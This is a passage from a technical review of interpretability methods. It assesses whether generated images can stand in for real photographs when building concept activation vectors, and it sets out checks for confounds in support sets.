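All four generators agreed least with the search-engine images. These images may have stronger confounds, or the attributes they show, such as "fin" and "cast iron", may be harder to depict. Astolfi and colleagues can't separate the two explanations because they used only one real source per attribute. Collecting search-engine photographs for the textures as well would help.

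In the table, the ImageNet attributes, which include "kitchen" and "guitarist", did slightly better than the textures with Stable Diffusion 1.5. This also qualifies the conclusion of Campi and colleagues that generated images work particularly well for simpler attributes such as textures. Textures had an advantage mainly over the search-engine group.

### Importance scores

An analyst usually wants a CAV to explain a classification, so Astolfi and colleagues also tested whether generated images change the explanation. They paired each attribute with an ImageNet category, such as "striped" with zebra, and used Visual-TCAV to estimate how much the attribute contributes to that category's score. The average absolute difference between importance scores from generated and real images was 0.039 for Flux, 0.041 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.043 for GPT-Image-1.

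The typical difference of 0.04 is more than half of the typical importance score. Scores averaged 0.071 with real images and between 0.032 and 0.043 with generated ones. For "striped" and zebra, the score was 0.195 with real images, 0.111 with Flux and 0.033 with Stable Diffusion 3.5. Astolfi and colleagues also paired "tattoo" with zebra, which scored 0.040 with Stable Diffusion 3.5, so an analyst who relied on that generator would conclude that tattoos matter slightly more than stripes for recognising a zebra.

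Astolfi and colleagues then used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check whether the real and generated scores have the same distribution. The test measures the largest gap, across all thresholds, between the share of real scores below a threshold and the share of generated scores below it. This gap was 20 percentage points for Flux, 25 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 32 for GPT-Image-1. If the distributions were the same, gaps this large would occur less than one time in a million.

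Such a result can occur even when the average difference is small, because the test compares shares rather than the sizes of the differences. If most scores lie close together, lowering them all by 0.02 can move many of them below a threshold. Significance also depends on the number of scores. The study has 2,100 category images, and with that many independent scores in each group, a gap of about 8 percentage points would reach the same significance level. Scores from the same network and category are not independent, so the test also overstates the certainty of the result.

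The test can also miss important differences. If using generated images swapped the scores for "striped" and "spotted", the two distributions would still be identical. An analyst can learn more from the absolute difference for each attribute, compared with the size of its score.

### Editing the attribute out

In their last test, Astolfi and colleagues told GPT-Image-1 to remove the attribute completely from the category images and otherwise keep them as similar as possible. If a CAV represents the attribute, its importance score should fall after this edit. The score fell by an average of 0.031 with real support images, 0.016 with those from Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and 0.013 with those from GPT-Image-1.

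In the editing test, the average score fell by 44% for real images and by 37% to 41% for generated ones, so the relative effect was nearly the same. The absolute fall was smaller for generated images, but their scores also started lower. Astolfi and colleagues count the smaller fall as a further sign that generated images don't reproduce the behaviour of real ones, but it adds little to the finding that generated images give lower scores.

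The test also depends on the editor, which probably can't remove "glass" from a beer glass or "feline" from a leopard and leave the rest unchanged. To check the edits, Astolfi and colleagues used the real support images to measure the fall in importance, then compared it with the fall in the network's probability for the category. Images that lost more importance also tended to lose more probability (rank correlation 0.656).

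Successful removal would produce this result, but an editor that ruined the whole leopard would also lower both numbers. The correlation also leaves much unexplained, since a curve fitted to the data had a typical error of 0.24 in predicting the fall in probability.

GPT-Image-1, which edited the photographs, is also one of the three generators under test. Its edits may add its own style to the photographs. If a CAV from its images partly represents that style, the added style raises the score while the loss of the attribute lowers it. This could partly explain why the score fell least for GPT-Image-1. Repeating the test with another editor, and with edits that remove something irrelevant, would show how much of the change comes from the editing itself.

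### Why the conclusions differ

Campi and colleagues conclude that generated images can give faithful CAVs, while Astolfi and colleagues conclude that they have a limited ability to reproduce key aspects of real ones. Their results also differ, with lower agreement on the shared attributes in the later study. The generators may be one reason, since Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that newer models tend to produce less varied images from short prompts. But SDXL did no worse than the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the earlier study.

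Image preparation also differed. Campi and colleagues discarded defective images before computing the CAVs, a step the later procedure omits. Astolfi and colleagues' fixed templates may also not match the reference photographs. Running Stable Diffusion 1.5 through the later procedure, with and without the filter, would show how much each change matters.

The studies also set different standards. Campi and colleagues judged the generated images mainly by whether the directions were similar, while Astolfi and colleagues asked whether the explanations stayed the same, which is harder to achieve. With Flux, for instance, "striped" had a cosine of 0.58, slightly above Flux's average, but its importance for zebra was only 57% of the value from real images.

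### Evidence from other groups and from medicine

No other group seems to have replicated these comparisons. The closest independent evidence concerns single units. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) trained a network to recognise scenes and generated two counterparts for each of 793 photographs. They gave SDXL only the type of scene and a list of the objects in the photograph, while generation with Stable Diffusion 1.5 started from the photograph itself.

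When a unit's label matched an object in the photograph, the photograph activated the unit more than its counterpart did in 66% of comparisons with the SDXL images and 74% with the others. Moderate JPEG compression of the photographs did not produce the same pattern, so a general loss of image quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although strong blur did have an effect. Differences also appeared when the experiment was repeated with another dataset, network and generator (FLUX.1).

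For units that responded strongly to the photograph, the figure was over 90% with both kinds of generated image. But Sen Sarma and colleagues chose these units because the photograph activated them to at least 80% of their maximum, so almost any other image would activate them less, even a second photograph of a similar scene. The comparison of units chosen by label avoids this problem, but it too lacks a second photograph as a baseline. SDXL may also have left out some of the listed objects, which would lower the activations even if the network responded to generated and real images in the same way.

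By contrast, Kopf and colleagues found that output units responded slightly more to generated images than to photographs, so networks don't seem to respond more weakly to generated images in general. The result may depend on the layer and on how prominently the image shows the attribute. Kopf and colleagues used close-ups of a single category, whereas Sen Sarma and colleagues used scenes with many objects.

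Astolfi and colleagues leave specialised fields to future work, and medical researchers still tend to build support sets from real images. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) used retinal images in which the relevant signs of disease had been outlined, and tried both whole images and images with everything around those signs masked out.

*Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* uses 45 hand-inspected images for each example set. Instruments often appear alongside polyps, so 20 of the images with polyps and 20 of those without include instruments. A generated set for "polyp" would need the same balance, and a specialist would have to confirm that the generated polyps look like real ones.

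## Checking a support set before relying on it

Balancing the instruments across polyp images works because somebody already knew that instruments accompany polyps. For a new attribute, the analyst first has to find the confounds. The table lists the checks, starting with those that take the least work.

| Check | What it exposes or removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| List what both sets contain | Wrong word senses, missing attributes, objects and settings that accompany the attribute | Style, and anything the lister can't name |
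| Take controls from the same source and template | The source's style, shared framing | Whatever the attribute's name brings into the picture |
| Make matched pairs by editing | Backgrounds, poses, other objects | The editor's traces and side effects |
| Repeat with other sources | Habits of a single source | Confounds common to all the sources |
| Compare with random sets | Results that any images would give | Every systematic confound |
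| Test on labelled photographs | Dependence on each confound tested | Confounds that nobody suspected |

### Listing the contents

A repeated background is much easier to notice in a grid of the whole set than in one image at a time. The analyst can count such repeats by hand in a set of 30 images, but with several hundred it is quicker to use a model that names the contents of each image.

Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, automate the count for generated images with a method called Concept2Concept. The user chooses some prompts and generates several images for each. A detection model, usually Florence-2, names the objects and people in every image and marks where they are. The method then computes how often each thing appears, which things appear together, and how much a thing's frequency depends on the prompt:

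CV = (standard deviation of its frequency across prompts) / (its average frequency)

In a support set, the coefficient of variation (CV) helps to trace a confound to its cause. Suppose the prompts ask for striped shirts, striped animals and striped awnings. If a wall appears in 80%, 70% and 90% of the images, respectively, its CV is 0.1, so the cause is probably something the prompts share, such as the template. If grass appears in 90% of the animal images but in none of the others, its CV is 1.4, and the analyst should prompt for animals in other settings.

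Abdel Magid and colleagues generated images of people of various ages jogging, sprinting and running. Women appeared in about 60% of the jogging images, and men in about 80% of the running images. If the jogging images were used as controls for a "running" support set, the two sets would therefore differ in gender as well as pace. The researchers also examined a synthetic version of ImageNet, made with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from the category names. The images for "turnstile" showed a band of that name, and those for "redbone", a breed of hound, showed people. The researchers found these faults because a detector reported dreadlocks together with beanies, masks and skis.

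For probing, the analyst should list what appears in the control images in the same way, then rank each item by the difference between its frequencies in the two sets, since an item biases the probe direction only if those frequencies differ. Small sets are enough to find large confounds. With 30 images in each set, a difference between 90% and 20% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Finding a difference of 10 points takes several hundred images.

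The list depends on the detector. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared five detectors and found that DETR, which detects only a fixed set of categories, was of little use. They also note that the method doesn't capture artistic style. How often something appears in the images doesn't show whether the network responds to it, so a wall in every image is harmless if walls barely change the features.

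### Controls that change one word

The simplest way to balance the confounds is to replace "striped" with "plain" in the prompt, as suggested earlier for templates, and keep the same generator and settings. For a retrieved set, the analyst searches for "striped shirt" and "plain shirt" on the same engine and filters both sets of results by the same rule.

The match can be approximate. In the earlier example, dry grass appears in 90% of the striped images and 20% of the controls, and it changes the features 1.5 times as much as stripes do. The computed direction therefore has a cosine of 0.69 with the true one. If grass appears in 80% of a new set of controls, it contributes only (0.9 − 0.8) × 1.5 = 0.15. The cosine rises to 1/√(1 + 0.15²), or 0.99, and the angle falls from 46 degrees to about 9. Even if a fifth of the new controls have stripes, the cosine is 0.98.

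However, changing one word can change more than one property of the images. A generator might put striped shirts on sailors and plain ones on office workers, so the analyst should also list what the new control images contain.

The replacement word also affects what the direction means. With plain controls, the direction may respond to any pattern, including dots. With dotted controls, it separates stripes from dots but also points away from whatever is specific to dots. Mixing plain, dotted and checked controls makes the result depend less on any one of them.

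### Swapping a single attribute

Matched pairs remove most confounds, even ones that nobody has noticed, but it is difficult to change only one property.

In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) worked on this problem with birds. Their 38,400 generated images each show a species with one attribute it doesn't normally have, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. When they asked the generator FLUX.1 for that bird, it produced an ordinary blue jay, so they developed a method called Tied Diffusion Guidance.

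The method generates two pictures at once from the same random noise. One prompt asks for a blue jay with a yellow crown, and the other for just a bird with a yellow crown, which is easy to draw. At each denoising step, FLUX.1 predicts the noise in both pictures. Where the two predictions are most alike, the method replaces both with their average, and elsewhere each picture keeps its own. The share of positions that it averages is

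η = ((*t* − *t*ₘᵢₙ) / (*t*ₘₐₓ − *t*ₘᵢₙ))¹⁰

where *t* falls from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished picture). Above *t*ₘₐₓ, η is 1 and the pictures develop together. Below *t*ₘᵢₙ, it is 0 and they develop separately. The tenth power makes the change abrupt, so that halfway between the two limits η is already only about 0.001. The early steps are meant to carry the yellow crown into both pictures, and the later ones make one of them a blue jay. The method discards the other.

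Text-to-image generation still fails often. Bader and colleagues generated 500 images for each of 1,485 combinations of species and attribute, had a vision-language model check them, and kept the best 50. For 44% of the combinations, fewer than 50 images passed. People then checked samples and removed more combinations, leaving 768 that covered 33 species and 32 attributes.

Bader and colleagues used the images to test concept bottleneck models. These models first predict a list of attributes and then derive the category from it, so people can read the reasons for the answer. The table shows percentages for three of the models and for people.

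| | Attributes correct on ordinary photographs | New attribute found | Replaced attribute still reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck model, parts trained separately | 95.9 | 40.8 | 48.4 |
| Bottleneck model, parts trained together | 96.1 | 34.3 | 46.0 |
| Concept embedding model | 77.9 | 45.7 | 12.8 |
| People | 79.4 | 94.0 | 3.2 |

The first two models reported the original attribute more often than its replacement in the picture. This strongly suggests that they recognise the species and then list its usual attributes, as Bader and colleagues conclude. Their accuracy of about 96% on ordinary photographs did not reveal this, because a blue jay in those photographs always has a blue crown.

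Bader and colleagues also stress that every model found the new attribute less than 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. But a model that tends to answer "absent" will fall below 50% even if it uses the right part of the picture. The concept embedding model found the new attribute much more often than it reported the old one, so it seems to respond partly to what is visible. Testing the models on generated birds with their usual attributes would show how much of the failure comes from the generated style.

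The results also matter for filtering. When choosing among the possible attributes, CLIP and similar models picked the new one in 39% to 47% of cases, compared with 92% for people and 9% for guessing. A CLIP filter may therefore reject a correct picture of an unusual combination and keep an ordinary blue jay instead.

The images in *SUB* are not matched pairs, because the discarded picture shows a different bird. To use them for a probe, an analyst would also need images of ordinary blue jays from the same generator.

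### Editing photographs into pairs

Editing an existing photograph gives a closer pair, but editors that work from a prompt often change other things too. *Causal-Adapter* (2026) shows this for faces. When one editing method made a man "old", it also added glasses with one wording of the rest of the prompt but not with another. A second method, which learns special prompt words from several photographs, often altered the background.

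The same paper tests three recent editing models on photographs of celebrities, using classifiers to check the attributes after each edit. After age edits, the gender classifier was still right for 98% of the images from Nano Banana 2 and Flux.1 Kontext and 84% of those from Qwen-Image-Edit. After beard edits, it was right for only 50% of the images from Nano Banana 2, 44% from Flux.1 Kontext and 36% from Qwen-Image-Edit.

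The editors may not be the only cause of these low figures. The paper's own method, which is designed to avoid such side effects, scored 48% on the same test. The classifier was trained on photographs in which almost everyone with a beard is a man, so it may classify gender partly by the beard. An automatic check can therefore have the same confound that the edit was supposed to remove, so a person should look at a sample of the pairs.

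Causal-Adapter adds a trained network to Stable Diffusion and supplies the attributes as numbers instead of words. For faces, it was trained on 162,770 labelled photographs, and an analyst with that many labels has little need for images made from text. The method can also change properties that depend on the edited attribute, so making a face older may also remove its hair. That is sensible for predicting how someone would look in old age, but the baldness would be a confound in a matched pair for "old".

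Editing also introduces a confound, because only one image in each pair has passed through the editor. Let *u* be the effect of stripes on the features and *e* the editor's side effect. Adding stripes to plain photographs gives an average difference of *u* + *e*. Removing stripes from striped photographs and subtracting the edited image's features from the original's gives *u* − *e*. Averaging over equal numbers of both cancels *e*, provided that *e* is the same in both directions. The concept-removal test from Milan used edits in only one direction, so it could not separate the two effects.

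### Other sources and random sets

The next step is to repeat the whole probe with a second generator and with retrieved photographs, each with its own matched controls. If the result changes, at least one source has affected it, as seems to have happened with LINE's scores when its generator no longer matched the benchmark's. If the result stays the same, the style of one generator is unlikely to explain it.

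Agreement between support sets from different sources is weak evidence against a confound that the sources share. Photographs often show zebras in dry grass, and image generators are trained on photographs, so support sets from three sources may all have this background. Repeating the test is more informative when the analyst deliberately varies what the images show, for example by using striped animals outdoors in one set and striped furniture indoors in another.

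A random baseline shows what the method would produce from images with no common attribute. The analyst mixes the support and control images, splits them randomly into two groups and fits the probe again, perhaps 99 times. If only luck were involved, the real probe would separate new images better than all 99 about one time in 100. A stricter baseline uses support sets for unrelated attributes, such as "kitchen", from the same source, because these share the source's style. Like the significance test for TCAV scores, neither baseline would reveal the dry grass.

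### Photographs that separate the attribute from the confound

The most informative test uses real, human-labelled photographs that the analyst did not use to build the probe. Some should show the attribute without the confound, and others the confound without the attribute.

If a search for "striped" returned mostly shirts and curtains, and the controls were random photographs, the resulting probe might detect fabric instead of stripes. The table uses invented figures to compare this probe with one that does detect stripes, with 100 photographs per group.

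| Photographs (invented data) | Accepted by the fabric probe | Accepted by the stripe probe |
|---|---|---|
| Striped fabric | 94 | 92 |
| Stripes without fabric, such as zebras and road markings | 15 | 88 |
| Fabric without stripes | 85 | 9 |
| Neither | 7 | 6 |

A test using only the first and last groups would put accuracy at 93.5% for the fabric probe and 93% for the stripe probe. Across all four groups, the fabric probe's accuracy falls to 54%, while the stripe probe's is still 91%. The table also shows that the fabric probe responds mainly to fabric, since adding fabric raises its acceptance rate by 78 or 79 points and adding stripes raises it by only 8 or 9.

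Differences this large would be visible with 30 photographs per group. If the probe comes from generated images, its threshold may be wrong for photographs, so the analyst should compare the groups' average scores as well as their acceptance rates. People should assign the labels, because the same confound might lead CLIP to mark a photograph as striped.

Some groups may not exist. For example, floppy ears never appear without a head, so the analyst can test only heads without floppy ears. The test also covers only the confounds the analyst thought to include, which is why the list of contents comes first.

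### An agent that tests its own conclusions

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) automated a similar test in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. Their agent, SAIA, looks for attributes, such as flowers in a vase, that influence a vision model's score for an object. SAIA uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write code that generates images, edits them and records the vision model's scores.

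When SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes 20 prompts that all include the object, ten of them with the suspected attribute. If the scores for images from the two groups of prompts don't differ enough, SAIA starts a new round of experiments. In one case, it first concluded that a model gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. Among the test images, bears that a child was interacting with scored highest, so SAIA revised its hypothesis. SAIA usually stopped after two to four rounds.

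Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models, each built with one of 18 kinds of known dependence. Each model combines an object detector with a second model that checks for an attribute, and lowers the score when the attribute is missing. SAIA's conclusions predicted the scores better after more rounds, and better than the conclusions of three methods without self-testing. When the dependence was strong, a language model that compared the descriptions with the correct answer selected SAIA's in 59% to 62% of cases, a modest lead over the 50% expected with no preference.

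Ten further models each depended on two attributes. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five models that required both, but in only one of the five that responded to either. Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA stops once it has found one. For a model that responded to wooden benches or benches on beaches, it reported a preference for traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. Such benches are often wooden, so the self-test had not ruled out a confound. Similarly, even if a support set separates images with and without the attribute, something else may explain the separation.

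The image generator also affected the search. One model recognised ties better on men. Li and colleagues altered SAIA's prompts to vary the share of generated images that showed men, from none to all. SAIA found the model's dependence on gender every time, but it needed more rounds when men were common, presumably because it then had few images of women with ties for comparison. With unaltered prompts, the generator almost always drew a man for "a person wearing a tie".

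Li and colleagues also checked five conclusions about widely used models on real photographs. The effects had the same direction as in generated images but different sizes. In generated street scenes, the object detector YOLOv8 gave pedestrians an average score of 0.54 with a crosswalk and 0.33 without one. In photographs, the averages were 0.49 and 0.07. For CLIP, a classroom raised the score for "teacher" by 0.05 in generated images and 0.02 in photographs. Generated images can therefore reveal a dependence without measuring its size accurately. The photographs were not matched pairs, though, and pedestrians away from crosswalks may also be smaller or partly hidden.

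### Probing without support images

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, in *Text2Concept*, avoid support images altogether. They pass ImageNet photographs through both the network under study and CLIP's image encoder, then fit a linear map that minimises

average of ‖*W* *f*(*x*) + *b* − CLIP(*x*)‖²

The map turns the network's feature vectors into approximate CLIP vectors, which the analyst can compare with CLIP's vector for "striped" or any other phrase. Once the map exists, testing a new attribute takes almost no extra work.

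A map in the opposite direction, from CLIP's text vectors into the network's feature space, would give a CAV directly. Moayeri and colleagues tried this, but it worked less well. In a longer version of the paper, *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023), they suggest this may be because CLIP's space has fewer dimensions than those of most networks they studied.

The first map can also give a direction. If *t* is the text vector, the score *t* · (*W* *f*(*x*) + *b*) rises fastest along *W*ᵀ*t*. But because *W* predicts CLIP's vectors from the features, distractors can tilt this direction just as they tilt a classifier's CAV.

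Moayeri and colleagues tested 28 labelled attributes on a ResNet-50. The probability that an image with the attribute scored higher than one without it averaged 0.8, and was at least 0.75 for 72% of the attributes. This is useful for a method that needs no examples, but the test doesn't separate the attributes from things that appear alongside them.

Working without support images requires other assumptions, including that CLIP's text vector represents the attribute rather than its usual surroundings. The bird images give reason to doubt this, since CLIP often missed an attribute that didn't belong to the species.

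Another assumption is that text vectors and image vectors are comparable. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) points out that the two lie in separate regions of CLIP's space and subtracts an average from each before comparing them.

The method also assumes that the map carries over the attribute itself. If most of the striped things in the ImageNet photographs were zebras and tigers, the map could predict CLIP's response to stripes from the network's features for those animals, even if the network didn't represent stripes. The ImageNet photographs would then act as a hidden support set, and its confounds would be harder to see because nobody chose the images for the attribute.

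Methods that search for a suitable phrase also assume that the right phrase is among the candidates. Yamauchi and colleagues, whose method gave "whisker spots" for a cat, use the same kind of map. In their method, a language model and a vision-language model propose phrases that suit the image and the predicted category. If a confound is so odd that neither model proposes it, the method can't report it.

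Text2Concept is a useful second check on a support set because their errors have partly different causes. The test with four groups of photographs works for Text2Concept unchanged. Agreement between Text2Concept and a generated set is weaker evidence if the generator also uses a CLIP text encoder, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 does.

### What to disclose

A reader can judge a probe only with enough detail to look for confounds independently. A report should give:

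- the network and layer, whether the features are averages over positions, and any other layers the analyst tried;
- the exact prompts or queries for both sets, with the generator's version, settings and seeds, or the search engine and date;
- how many images the analyst collected and rejected, by what rule, and whether a person or a model applied it;
- the things whose frequency differs most between the support and control sets, with both frequencies;
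- how the analyst computed the region or direction, with the settings;
- the results for each source separately, alongside the random baselines;
- the results for labelled photographs by group, with the number of images in each;
- the checks that failed or that the analyst left out.

The conclusion should be no broader than the images. If all the support images for "stripes" show clothes and the analyst has tested nothing else, the finding applies only to striped clothes. The report should include the images, or links and feature vectors where copyright prevents publication.
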